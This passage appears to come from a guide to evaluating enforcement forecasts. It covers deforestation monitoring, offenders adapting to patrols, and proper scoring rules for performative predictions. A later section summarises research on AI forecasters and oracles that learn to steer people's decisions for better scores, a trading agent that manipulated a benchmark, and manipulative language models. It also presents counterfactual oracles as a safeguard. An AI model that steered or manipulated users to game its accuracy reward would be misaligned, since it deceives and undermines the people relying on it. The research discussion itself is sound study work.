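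Even if the neighboring municipalities did benefit, clearing may have moved farther away. Suppose enforcement in one municipality prevents 10 square kilometers of clearing there, and ranchers clear the same amount spread evenly over the other 520 municipalities. Clearing in each rises by only about 0.02 square kilometers, and the constant for that year absorbs the increase. The analysis would then count all 10 square kilometers as prevented, although total clearing had not changed. As in Bogotá, comparing places can't detect displacement that affects all of them equally.

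The test also leaves out land beyond the Amazon forest. Farmers are also clearing native vegetation in the Cerrado, a vast savanna to the south and east. If a company bought land there instead of clearing forest, the test would count that as a success for Ibama. According to *Identification of Deforestation Areas in the Amazon Rainforest Using Change Detection Models*, PRODES has provided annual maps of the Cerrado since 2016, the last year in the study. An evaluator could use them to look for this displacement in later years.

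Other policies have displaced clearing within the Amazon. Assunção and Gandour (2018), in *The Deforestation Menace*, found that protected areas kept their own forest standing but appeared to push clearing onto unprotected land, leaving the total unchanged. Ranchers can tell from a protected area's boundary where the rules are looser. DETER has no such boundary, which may be why clearing did not move to neighboring municipalities, but neither study tests this explanation.

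### The same clouds and the murder rate

Disputes over land cause much of the violence in the rural Amazon, so enforcement against clearing might also prevent killings. But it could increase them if people who lose their income from clearing turn to other crimes. *DETERring more than Deforestation* (Araujo, Possebom and Setti, 2025) estimated this effect on killings with the same cloud instrument, municipalities and years, and added controls for local economic output, population density and school quality.

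They report that each additional fine lowers the next year's homicide rate by 0.73 per 100,000 people, or 2.6% of the average, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.42. The first stage is somewhat stronger than in the deforestation article, with an F-statistic of 16.4. (Araujo and colleagues write that one percentage point more cloud reduces the number of fines by nearly nine. Their cloud variable runs from 0 to 1, so the correct figure is about 0.09.)

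The "homicide rate" in this result also includes suicides and deaths of undetermined intent. Araujo and colleagues include them because officials in the Amazon often misclassify violent deaths. When they count only assaults, the effect falls to 0.50 per 100,000 and is significant only at the 10% level.

Their figures also imply an effect on suicides alone, because the effects on each cause of death add up to the effect on the total. Adding suicides raises the average death rate by 3.86 and the effect of a fine by 0.178, so each fine appears to reduce recorded suicides by 4.6%, compared with only 2.2% for assaults. Araujo and colleagues argue that enforcement should, if anything, increase suicides by reducing incomes. The apparent fall might come from murders recorded as suicides, or from chance. Another possible explanation is that cloudy years reduce farm incomes and people are more likely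 to kill themselves or others in poorer years. The control for economic output should capture part of that effect, but perhaps not all.

Araujo and colleagues also calculate that, to explain the whole result, an omitted influence would have to account for 3.35% of the remaining variation in both cloud cover and the homicide rate. Their most important control, the index of farm prices, accounts for 1.88% of that variation in cloud cover and 0.08% in the homicide rate. They conclude that such an influence is implausible. This is somewhat reassuring, but a weaker influence could still make the estimate statistically insignificant without reducing it to zero, and an unmeasured influence need not resemble the available controls.

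The estimate that DETER prevented 1,477 homicides a year, a reduction of about 15%, is much less reliable than the effect per fine. Araujo and colleagues multiply 0.728 by the average number of fines in a municipality, its average population in hundreds of thousands, and the number of municipalities:

0.728 × 9.87 × 0.3948 × 521 ≈ 1,477.

This calculation attributes every fine to DETER, although Ibama also issued fines before DETER existed. It also assumes that populous municipalities receive as many fines as others and that a fine has the same effect on their murder rate, but most killings in a large city probably have nothing to do with clearing forest. With the figure for assaults alone, the same calculation gives about 1,000 fewer deaths a year, with a 95% interval from 2,200 fewer to 150 more.

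The two studies use the same instrument, so if clouds affect incomes directly, both results could be wrong. The homicide study therefore adds little support for the deforestation result. *Environmental enforcement, property rights, and violence* (de Oliveira and Miranda, 2024) provides more independent evidence. It compares changes in municipalities on the federal list for priority enforcement with changes elsewhere, and it too links enforcement to less violence and less clearing.

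### When satellites can see through clouds

The cloud method works only as long as clouds keep alerts from reaching Ibama. Radar satellites can detect clearing through clouds, and in 2022 Juan Doblas and colleagues described DETER-R, a warning system for tropical forests that uses radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites. DETER itself now combines images from several satellites with different levels of detail, according to *ForestEyes Project* (2022).

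Climate Policy Initiative's *How Better Monitoring and Law Enforcement Saved 60000 km2 of the Amazon* identifies seeing through clouds and sharper images as two advances that would improve Ibama's targeting. But they could also undermine the natural experiment. If radar alerts reached Ibama in all weather, a cloudy year would no longer reduce enforcement, so clouds could not be used as an instrument. Sharper images alone would do less damage, because an ordinary camera can't photograph the ground through clouds at any resolution.

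Politics may also have weakened the link between clouds and fines. Araujo and colleagues end their study in 2016 because, they say, the government gradually dismantled the system afterward, particularly under President Jair Bolsonaro from 2019 to 2022. If Ibama stops responding to alerts, clouds that block them have no effect. An evaluator who wants to use clouds for recent years should first re-estimate their effect on fines. The F-statistic was only 10 in the original data, so even a slightly weaker link would leave too little cloud-driven variation in fines to estimate the effect of enforcement.

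### Forecasts of future clearing

Imazon's PrevisIA, Google's ForestCast and WWF's Forest Foresight are meant to forecast where people will clear forest. The cloud studies can't establish whether such forecasts would help Ibama, because the studies measure what happens when inspectors lose alerts about clearing that has already begun. An inspector who arrives before any trees are cut may prevent the whole clearing, but will have no tractor to seize and perhaps nobody to fine.

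As with burglary, deterrence can make a forecast that was right about the untreated risk of clearing look too high. This can happen even if Ibama never receives the forecast, because inspectors responding to DETER may have prevented some of the clearing. If a forecast overestimates clearing after years with little cloud but is about right after cloudy years, in which enforcement was weaker, some of the apparent error is probably due to deterrence.

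To find out whether forecasts save forest, Ibama could choose by lottery which municipalities' forecasts its inspectors see. Both groups of municipalities would keep their DETER alerts and have the same number of inspection days, and PRODES would measure the clearing. If the unexplained variation in clearing has a standard deviation of 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, detecting a 10% reduction with 80% power would take about 900 municipality-years in each group. That would be about three and a half years if Ibama divided the 521 municipalities equally. Detecting a 25% reduction would take about 120 municipality-years in each group, so one year would be enough.

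These figures are valid only if municipalities are independent of each other, which is doubtful given the results for neighboring municipalities. Ibama could instead draw lots among the 85 groups of neighboring municipalities that Brazil calls microregions, but the trial would probably have to run longer.

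## Testing whether offenders adapt to the system

A trial of forecasts in the Amazon might find that they save forest in the first year but have no effect by the third, because landowners have learned which clearings bring inspectors. Offenders can learn where patrols go, what sensors miss, how inspectors check and when a campaign ends. Each kind of learning can leave a sign in the data that could also have other causes.

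| What offenders learn | Sign in the data | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest clearing a satellite detects | More clearings just below that size, and a growing gap between alerts and an independent measure | More small farmers, or a change in one of the measures |
| Where and when patrols come | Officers catch fewer people there while total harm stays the same, or offenses move to other hours | Deterrence too small to show in the total |
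| How inspectors check | A change in method, such as hiding goods | A change in supply or demand |
| When the campaign ends | An effect that fades | Officers who lose interest |

An evaluator should look for bunching below a detection threshold by counting offenses in narrow bands on both sides of it. Suppose a satellite detects clearings of 25 hectares or more. Before its launch, a region had 100 clearings a year of 20 to 25 hectares and 90 of 25 to 30. If the counts afterward are 100 and 50, landowners have given up 40 clearings. If they are 140 and 50, landowners have probably made 40 clearings slightly smaller. The smaller band's share rises in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it to tell deterrence from evasion.

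### Small clearings in the Brazilian Amazon

The satellite behind Brazil's early DETER alerts could not reliably detect clearings smaller than 25 hectares. According to *Deforestation Scale and Farm Size the Need for Tailoring Policy in Brazil* (2015), such clearings made up less than a quarter of the deforested area in 2002 and more than half by the early 2010s. DETER began in 2004, so the timing is consistent with evasion, but the share of small clearings could also have risen because large clearings declined.

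*Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) tested whether landowners were evading PRODES, the annual survey that the cloud studies used to measure clearing. In 2008 the government also began using PRODES for enforcement, restricting credit in heavily deforested municipalities and identifying the owners of newly cleared land. Richards and colleagues compared PRODES with Global Forest Change (GFC), a University of Maryland satellite dataset that also covers dry forest, regrowth and clearings smaller than PRODES's 6.25-hectare minimum.

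From 2002 to 2008, PRODES and GFC roughly agreed, with PRODES recording about 19,000 square kilometers of clearing a year and GFC about 20,000. From 2009 to 2013, PRODES recorded about 5,000 a year and GFC about 10,000. Richards and colleagues estimate that PRODES missed nearly 9,000 square kilometers in total because landowners avoided detection. The gap was widest in northern Mato Grosso and northeastern Pará, where clearing was profitable and many landowners had hired mapping experts to register their property.

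A change in GFC could also have created the gap. Kalamandeen, Gloor and colleagues (2018), in *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia*, compared the two sources within the same primary forest. GFC's estimates were about 34% below those of PRODES in 2001–2003 and 72% above them in 2012–2014. GFC counts small clearings that PRODES excludes, so for its early estimates to be lower, it must have missed other clearings that PRODES recorded. If GFC missed fewer of these in later years, the gap would have widened even without any change in landowners' behavior.

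Kalamandeen and colleagues also found that, within the forest that PRODES monitors, clearings under 6.25 hectares rose from about 23% of the deforested area in 2004 to 53% in 2013. Their share would have risen that much even if their total area had stayed the same, as long as the area of larger clearings fell by about 73%. PRODES, which counts only the larger clearings, recorded an 84% fall between 2004 and 2012.

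The number of clearings of each size is more informative. These figures cover the whole Amazon, including the parts outside Brazil.

| Size of clearing | Change in number, 2001–2007 to 2008–2014 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hectare | +31% | 0.16 |
| 1 to 6.25 hectares | +3% | 0.9 |
| 6.25 to 50 hectares | −25% | 0.01 |
| Over 1,000 hectares | −73% | 0.004 |

Nearly all the growth is in clearings under one hectare, and a landowner trying to stay below 6.25 hectares would have no reason to stop at one. The data group clearings of 6.25 to 50 hectares together, so they can't show whether clearings cluster just below DETER's limit of 25 hectares. Kalamandeen and colleagues think evasion may explain part of the growth, but they also suggest that small farmers may be clearing more and that GFC may count fire damage as clearing. They found the same pattern in Bolivia, where enforcement is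 weaker. Climate Policy Initiative reports that the share of small clearings made by owners of small properties rose sharply in Pará in the late 2000s. Its *Strengthening Brazil's Forest Protection in a Changing Landscape* adds that the data don't show why Pará and Mato Grosso differ.

Brazilian researchers disputed the evasion claim. Bustamante, Valeriano and colleagues (2017), in *Are Brazil deforesters avoiding detection?*, called the analysis biased and not very robust. Rajão, Moutinho and Soares (2017), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Brazil's Forest Monitoring Systems*, objected that the analysis ignored Brazil's other monitoring systems, including DETER-B, which covers small plots. The original team defended its finding in *Enforcement Evasion Highlights Need for Better Satellite‐Based Forest Governance*. Both sides can agree that large clearings fell steeply. Leah VanWey, a co-author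 of the evasion study, told Brown University (2016) that enforcement had been "incredibly effective in protecting primary forest."

There is good evidence that large clearings declined much more than small ones, but only weak evidence that landowners deliberately made their clearings smaller. If some did, the cloud studies overstate the amount of forest that enforcement saved, because PRODES would count a switch to small clearings as a reduction in deforestation. Richards and colleagues recommend separating monitoring from enforcement, which would give landowners less reason to avoid the system that measures deforestation.

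### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

Trials can test for adaptation more directly by varying how easily offenders can predict enforcement. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where such checks had been extremely rare. The trial covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. In the larger second phase, a lottery assigned checkpoints to 123 of 183 stations, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*.

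Police chiefs ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held all their checkpoints at the top-ranked place, while others rotated among the three on random days. A week after the campaign, police in every group were supposed to hold one final check at the second-ranked place, stopping vehicles at random or at fixed intervals. About 60% of the stations did so.

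| Outcome | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Nighttime accidents in the station's whole area | No significant change | −35% |
| Nighttime deaths in the whole area | No significant change | −36% (p = 0.08) |
| Drunk drivers caught per night, as checks became more frequent | Fell | Steady |
| Drunk drivers caught at the final check, compared with control stations | −32% | −63% |

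(The abstract credits rotating checkpoints with 17% fewer accidents and 25% fewer deaths, but the text gives those figures for all the stations with checkpoints.)

The accident records, which covered every road, suggest that many drivers responded to fixed checkpoints by changing routes. A police chief who looked only at the number of drivers caught would probably conclude instead that the checkpoints had reduced drunk driving. The difference in accidents between fixed and rotating stations was statistically significant, but the difference in deaths was not. Daytime accidents rose in the rotating stations, possibly because some people traveled earlier, but that rise could be due to chance.

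In the final checks, police caught 32% fewer drivers on the second road, although they should have caught more if drivers had taken it to avoid the fixed checkpoint. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model of how drivers learn. In the model, drivers who met a checkpoint on the main road expected others on the second, but soon tried the third and found it clear. The final checks didn't cover the third road, so the claim that drivers tried it depends on the model.

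### Predictable and unpredictable inspections in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a trial of inspections run with the national fisheries agency during the 2015 ban. Fish vendors travel in groups, called circuits, and sell at different street markets on different days of the week. The researchers assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections, 39 on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

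To measure illegal sales independently, the researchers sent people posing as customers to ask for hake. These shoppers made about 900 visits without knowing which markets were due for inspections. Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points relative to the control group. When the researchers also counted hake that vendors hid or described as frozen, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant.

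| Schedule | Change in stalls selling any hake, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6 | −22 to +10 |
| Unpredictable | −19 | −38 to −1 |

The difference between the schedules (p = 0.036) is reasonable evidence that unpredictable visits work better, but the intervals leave the size of the advantage very uncertain. Vendors also sold more hake on days and at markets that inspectors didn't visit. That comparison is weaker because the inspectors chose which of a circuit's markets to visit.

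The mystery shoppers also recorded how vendors changed their methods. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake either hid it or claimed to have frozen it before the ban. Inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who made that claim, although many admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh. An evaluation based on fines would have counted many of these sales as compliance. In control markets more than 10 kilometers from any inspected circuit, the shoppers found no hiding or freezing.

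Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also conclude that more frequent inspections backfired. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points, while visits twice a week reduced them by only 7. They suggest that vendors learn from each visit how to avoid a fine. Suppose the fine is $200. If inspectors come on 20% of days, a vendor who sells openly can expect to lose $40 a day. If they come twice as often but vendors have learned to avoid half the fines, the expected loss is still $40. This explanation is plausible, but the difference between weekly and twice-weekly visits has a p-value of 0.28, so the trial doesn't establish that more frequent inspections are less effective.

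### Predicting where drug traffickers will go

A drug trafficker who avoids one town may take a road hundreds of kilometers away, so searching the area around a crackdown could miss the new route. In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, Dell (2015) addressed this problem by predicting the detours. The study uses close mayoral elections from 2007 to 2010 involving the National Action Party (PAN), which led Mexico's crackdown on drug trafficking. Towns where a PAN candidate barely won should resemble those where one barely lost, so comparing them approximates a randomized experiment.

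In the simplest version of the model, traffickers take the shortest route to the US border that avoids towns with a narrowly elected PAN mayor. Each such victory therefore changes the predicted routes elsewhere. When a town gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18%, and the monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. Dell didn't use changes in seizures to estimate the routes, so the rise in seizures is a test of the model. But seizures also depend on how hard police look, so some of the rise could reflect police attention to the extra violence.

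The study doesn't estimate what share of the drugs took another route and what share never moved, because that would require doubtful assumptions about production and seizure rates. It also found that narrow PAN victories led to about 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 people a year in the towns with the crackdowns, which an evaluator who counted only drug offenses would miss. Killings apparently rose because rival traffickers fought over territory held by weakened groups.

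### Why the best patrol plan doesn't follow the risk ranking

A simple inspection game explains why predictable patrols can fail. An offender gains 4 at site A or 2 at site B if nobody is watching, and loses 6 if caught. There is one patrol, and it catches anyone who offends where it is. If it goes to A with probability p and otherwise to B, the offender's expected payoffs are

A: 4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p

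B: 2p − 6(1 − p) = 8p − 6.

Site A would rank as riskier based on past records, because an unwatched offender prefers it. But if the patrol always goes to A, the offender can go to B and gain 2.

| Share of patrols at A | Expected payoff at A | Expected payoff at B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −6 | 2 |
| 80% | −4 | 0.4 |
| 5/9 (about 56%) | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 0% | 4 | −6 |

The payoffs are equal when 4 − 10p = 8p − 6, or p = 5/9. An offender then loses about 1.6 on average at either site. The riskier site still gets more patrols, but only slightly. Any share between 40% and 75% for the riskier site makes offending unprofitable at both sites, and 5/9 gives the largest margin of safety.

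Retraining can send the patrol back and forth here too, because once the patrol stays at A, all the offenses occur at B and the new forecast ranks B first. A risk forecast estimates where offenders go under the current patrols, but a good plan also has to account for where they would go if the patrols changed.

The result depends on how likely the patrol is to catch an offender and how much the offender loses if caught. If the patrol catches only half the offenders at the site it is patrolling, the best split is two-thirds at A and one-third at B, and the offender still gains about 0.7 at either site. If it catches all of them but the loss is less than about 2.8, no split deters offending at both sites, and it may be better to protect one site fully. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an agency with few inspectors similarly does better in the long run by targeting one market.

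Banerjee and colleagues used their richer model to simulate the best way to use 20 checkpoints in Rajasthan over 100 days. The resulting plan put only 8 of them on the top-ranked road and 12 on the other two, and it reduced drunk driving by 67% in the simulation. This prediction is consistent with the trial's result that rotating checkpoints worked better.

### Green security games

The inspection game is a small example of a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a patrol plan and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. Security agencies have used such games to protect airports, ports and trains. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) explains why researchers had to change them for poaching and illegal fishing, where many offenders act repeatedly and spend little time studying the patrols. Their frequent offenses provide enough data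 to estimate how they choose targets, so the planner doesn't have to assume that they are perfectly informed and rational.

PAWS, the ranger-patrol system from the tests in Uganda and Cambodia, combines a forecast with a game of this kind. *AI for Social Impact* describes its forecasting model, which estimates how likely rangers are to find a snare in each area for a given amount of patrolling. A second module uses these estimates to divide patrol effort among areas, and a third turns the result into routes that suit the terrain. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) argues that this is better than choosing routes from experience, because poachers can learn to avoid those routes. According to Xu and colleagues, a later version also sends some patrols to places where the forecast is uncertain to collect data.

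An evaluator should check what the planner maximizes, because the plan that finds the most snares may not prevent the most poaching. A plan may also work only against the kind of poacher its designers assumed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (2018), for example, tested its patrol strategies against simulated poachers on grids no larger than seven by seven cells.

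In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) used records from two Ugandan parks between 2010 and 2016 to test whether offenders actually reacted to patrols. They estimated how patrols in each one-square-kilometer cell affected the chance of finding illegal activity there later, controlling for current patrol effort and each cell's own baseline. An increase of one standard deviation in a year's patrolling lowered the odds of finding illegal activity the next year by about 26%.

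This result is less secure than it looks because the study reports no standard errors. Its yearly estimates for both past and current patrols are also the same in the two parks to three decimal places, which suggests an error in the table. Nor does the study establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that finding snares deters poachers more than patrolling does. If a cell has more snares than its own average in one year, it must average fewer in the other years, so the model would show a drop after rangers found snares even if the rangers had deterred nobody.

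Researchers found more poaching in cells whose neighbors had more past detections, and they interpret this as poachers moving away from rangers. The pattern could also mean that poaching rises and falls across whole areas of the park. The study gives some support for modeling poachers' reactions, but its estimates are too uncertain to use for planning patrols.

### False reports

People can also give an agency false information. The closest evidence in these studies is that Chilean vendors claimed their fresh fish was frozen. None of the studies measured false crime reports, so it isn't clear how common they are.

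Suppose someone files false burglary reports in a quiet cell until its forecast rises to 30%, then stops when patrols arrive. The records would show that burglary disappeared, and an evaluator would credit the patrols. If the false reports continued in cells held out from patrols, even a randomized comparison would overstate the patrols' effect. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the share of reports that officers confirm across cells and periods, or by surveying residents. A survey would also detect whether offenders are frightening victims into not reporting real crimes.

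### Should an agency publish its forecasts?

In the inspection game, the agency can publish the odds but not the patrol's location. An offender who knows the patrol goes to A five times in nine still expects to lose 1.6 at either site, but one who knows where the patrol is tonight can go to the other site and gain 2.9 on average. Publishing the odds can even help the agency, because an offender who wrongly believes the patrol always goes to A will try B.

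In the Rajasthan simulations, it also helped for the police to be somewhat open about their plans. Announcing the start of the campaign increased the simulated fall in drunk driving from 67% to 72%. If drivers knew the police's usual strategy, the best plan was a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the main road, which reduced simulated drunk driving by 97%. The remaining 10% were still necessary, because otherwise drivers would have known that the other roads were clear. The police did not test either policy, and the 97% estimate is based on the assumption that drivers' beliefs about the police are correct.

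Publishing a forecast also lets residents take precautions, and it lets outsiders check the forecast's accuracy and look for signs that the forecaster has adjusted it to get a better score. The main argument for secrecy is that offenders can use the forecast too. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite research on incentive schemes suggesting that people game a scheme less when it is unpredictable and opaque.

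Publishing forecasts is riskiest when police always patrol the highest-ranked places, because the forecast then reveals the patrol plan. Delaying publication may not help much, since most of the boxes on the Los Angeles algorithm's map were still there a month later. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, its accuracy and the share of patrols sent to random places, but show the detailed maps only to independent evaluators.

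### A schedule for testing adaptation

From the start, an agency should make some of its inspections, perhaps one in ten, at places and times chosen at random from outside the forecast. This is especially important for offenses such as drunk driving or poaching, which rarely enter the records unless officers find them. If officers find fewer offenses at forecast sites and more at random ones, offenders are probably moving. Officers must search equally thoroughly each time, or a change in their effort will look like a change in offending. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of random inspections that find an offense, the agency needs about 430 random inspections in each of the two periods it compares. At ten a week, each period would last about ten months.

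The agency should also estimate the effect of enforcement more than once. In the invented city, holding out 10 of the 100 flagged cells each week for half a year would give an estimated effect of 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. But comparing two such half-years would have an 80% chance of detecting a decline only if the effect had fallen by about 12 of those 15 points. Since holdouts also allow extra burglaries, the agency might run one at the start and another in the second or third year, rather than holding out cells continuously.

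The length of follow-up can change the conclusion. In Rajasthan, the fall in drunk driving on the second road near fixed checkpoints lasted an estimated 39 days, so a one-month follow-up would have made it look permanent. In simulations by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, frequent inspections reduce illegal sales faster at first, do worse than infrequent ones between periods 12 and 24, and then do better again. Their trial lasted one month, so it couldn't test whether frequent inspections eventually do better again.

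Drivers and fish vendors can change their habits within weeks, but the shift toward smaller clearings in Brazil took most of a decade. A forest agency that introduces a sharper satellite should therefore keep counting clearings just above and below both the old and new detection limits for several years. If landowners had been keeping clearings below the old limit to avoid detection, fewer clearings should cluster just below it once the new satellite can detect them.

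## Checking whether the scoring rewards forecasts that steer events

Forecasters can adapt to the way an agency scores them, just as offenders may adapt to enforcement. If police act on the forecasts, a forecaster may get a better score by changing what happens than by predicting it more accurately.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives a forecaster the best expected score. The Brier score is proper when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. For a true probability q and a forecast p, the expected loss is

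(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest, at 0.25, when q is 50%. A forecaster with no influence on q can reduce only the error, so the best report is q. But if q depends on p, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by reporting a p that moves q closer to 0% or 100%, and this may lower the total even if the error rises.

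### When patrols find what they look for, and when they deter

Suppose officers search a neighborhood for drugs more thoroughly when the forecast p is higher, so they record an incident with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Elsewhere, patrols deter burglars, so the probability of a burglary is 0.6 − 0.5p.

| Case | Forecast | Probability that follows | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug searches | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
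| Drug searches | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Drug searches | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Burglary patrols | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Burglary patrols | 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.23875 |
| Burglary patrols | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |

In the drug case, 50% is the only forecast that comes true, and it has the highest loss. For a forecast p, the loss is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), which falls as p moves toward 0% or 100%. Since those two forecasts score equally well, a forecaster could have police search one neighborhood and ignore another with the same drug use, without getting a worse score.

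Ordinary retraining does not lead to these extreme forecasts. If analysts replace each forecast with the latest recorded rate, its distance from 50% shrinks by a fifth every round, so the forecasts approach 50%, which gets the worst score available. But a police force might test two vendors and keep the one with the lower loss. A vendor that always says 50% loses 0.25 on every forecast, while one that says only 0% or 100% loses 0.10 on average. A hundred forecasts from each would be enough to show the difference. The force would then choose the vendor whose forecasts steer its officers, even if the vendor never intended that.

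In the burglary case, the incentive to exaggerate is tiny. A vendor testing forecasts of 40% and 42.5% would need about 75,000 of each to notice that the second scores better. The exaggeration is also harmless here, because it brings a few more patrols. But if the probability of a burglary given a forecast p is 0.9 − 0.5p, a forecast of 60% matches the resulting burglary rate, while a forecast of 57.5% scores best. The lower forecast gets a better score even though it brings fewer patrols and raises the burglary rate from 60% to 61.25%.

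The last row of the table matters more for enforcement. The untreated risk of burglary is 60%, but a forecaster who reports that risk has a loss of 0.30, while one who always says 50% has a loss of 0.25. A forecast of 50% would itself lower the risk to 35%. Scoring forecasters on deployed accuracy therefore discourages them from reporting the risk a commander needs to know.

### How far the best-scoring report can stray

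Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied the problem for strictly proper rules, under which only the true probability gets the best expected score if forecasts have no influence. They assume that the forecaster, but not whoever set the scoring rule, knows how the outcome responds to every possible report. The forecaster then picks the report with the best expected score. A report counts as honest if it equals the probability the forecaster assigns to the outcome given that report.

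For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are provably situations where only one report is honest and a dishonest report scores better. This can happen even when outcomes move less than forecasts do. If the way outcomes respond to forecasts is smooth and drawn at random from a broad enough class, the best-scoring report is provably almost never honest, except possibly when it is 0% or 100%.

With the Brier score and a yes-or-no outcome, the reason is easy to see. If a small change in the forecast moves the outcome's probability by f′ times as much, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

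p − q = f′ × (p − 0.5).

Both sides are zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the best report is exactly 50%. In the burglary case, f′ is −0.5, and −0.5 × (0.425 − 0.5) = 0.0375, which is the gap between 42.5% and 38.75%. Because the best report can't be more than 0.5 away from 0.5, the error is never more than half the steepest slope.

A forecaster can have a large effect on events even when its error is small. In the drug case, a forecast of 0% is only 10 percentage points from the rate recorded afterward, but 50 points from the forecast that would come true.

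For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as one likes, if the slope has a known limit. But any such rule must penalize the same small error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error within one point when the slope is at most 0.5, an exponential rule has to penalize a small error near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

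An agency can measure how much its forecasts influence events before it considers incentives. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) covers intervention tests for detecting this influence. In the burglary case, analysts could show commanders a forecast of 30% for some randomly chosen cells and 50% for others. Burglary would then occur in 45% of the first group and 35% of the second, and about 370 cell-weeks with each forecast would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The commanders would have to agree in advance to see some false figures.

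### Why AI researchers worry about this

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful systems, called oracles, that only answer questions. People act on an oracle's answers, so it can influence events even though it seems less dangerous than a system that can act directly. If its developers reward accuracy, it might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict, whether or not that is good for anyone.

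Developers could create this incentive by accident. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen, including a model that searches for the answer with the best expected score and a competition that keeps only the best-scoring models. The contest between crime-forecasting vendors is one such competition. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a recommendation system that is graded on how well it predicts clicks and could score better by changing what its users like. The system may not act on this incentive until its developers change how they train it.

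Hudson tested this in a simulation where a model forecast the results of eight possible actions and a decision maker chose among them. The training procedure let the model learn from its own influence on the choice. The model became very accurate about the chosen action because it steered the decision maker toward predictable ones. Its forecasts across all the actions got worse, and the decision maker's benefits stopped growing early. This shows that training can produce steering when the reward depends on somebody's decision. Hudson deliberately built in that dependence, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would create it.

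Developers now also train language models on the results of the models' own live forecasts. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects about 500 questions a day, such as whether Dallas's high temperature will fall in a certain range. The model searches the web and gives a probability, and the next day's outcome determines its reward. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. Han and colleagues did not test for steering, and no forecast could change the temperature in Dallas. But if people began to act on the forecasts, the same procedure would reward a model for influencing their behavior.

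Other experiments show that AI systems can influence people and markets. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found that more people reversed their beliefs about a financial question and committed money when exposed to language models than in a baseline without AI. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which a trading agent trained to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. The trading agent was rewarded for profit, and the persuasion experiment measured influence rather than the effects of training for accuracy. Together with Hudson's simulation, these results make steering by an AI forecaster plausible, but none shows a language model learning to steer outcomes from being scored on accuracy.

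### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" that cannot earn a reward by influencing people. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the design with a coin flip. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. On tails, nobody reads it, and an automatic process later rewards the system for accuracy. In practice, the hidden answers can be a small share of the total.

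The oracle learns to predict what happens when nobody sees its answer, so its forecasts can be wrong once they are published. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a simple model to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company on course to earn 6 would earn 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The model's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

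For enforcement, this drawback is mostly an advantage. The chance of a burglary is 60% if nobody reads the forecast and no patrol comes, so the forecaster scores best by reporting that untreated risk. The method amounts to running a silent test continuously and scoring the forecaster on the results. Like a holdout, it requires withholding some forecasts from the police.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the outcome would then reflect the second answer. Something similar happened in Los Angeles, where officers used the rival map to patrol on days when the algorithm's map was withheld.

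The method works only if the hidden forecasts determine the forecaster's whole reward. A vendor that hopes its published record will help renew its contract still has a reason to steer events. Hiding forecasts also doesn't correct inaccurate outcome records. In the drug case, the best hidden forecast is 10%, the rate at which officers record incidents without an extra search, but actual drug use could be much higher.

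### Scoring the error without the unpredictability

Another approach keeps the ordinary forecasts but removes the reward for making events predictable. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring an estimate of (p − q)² alone. For n outcomes that follow the same forecast f and the same action, with an observed rate r, the estimate is

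(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

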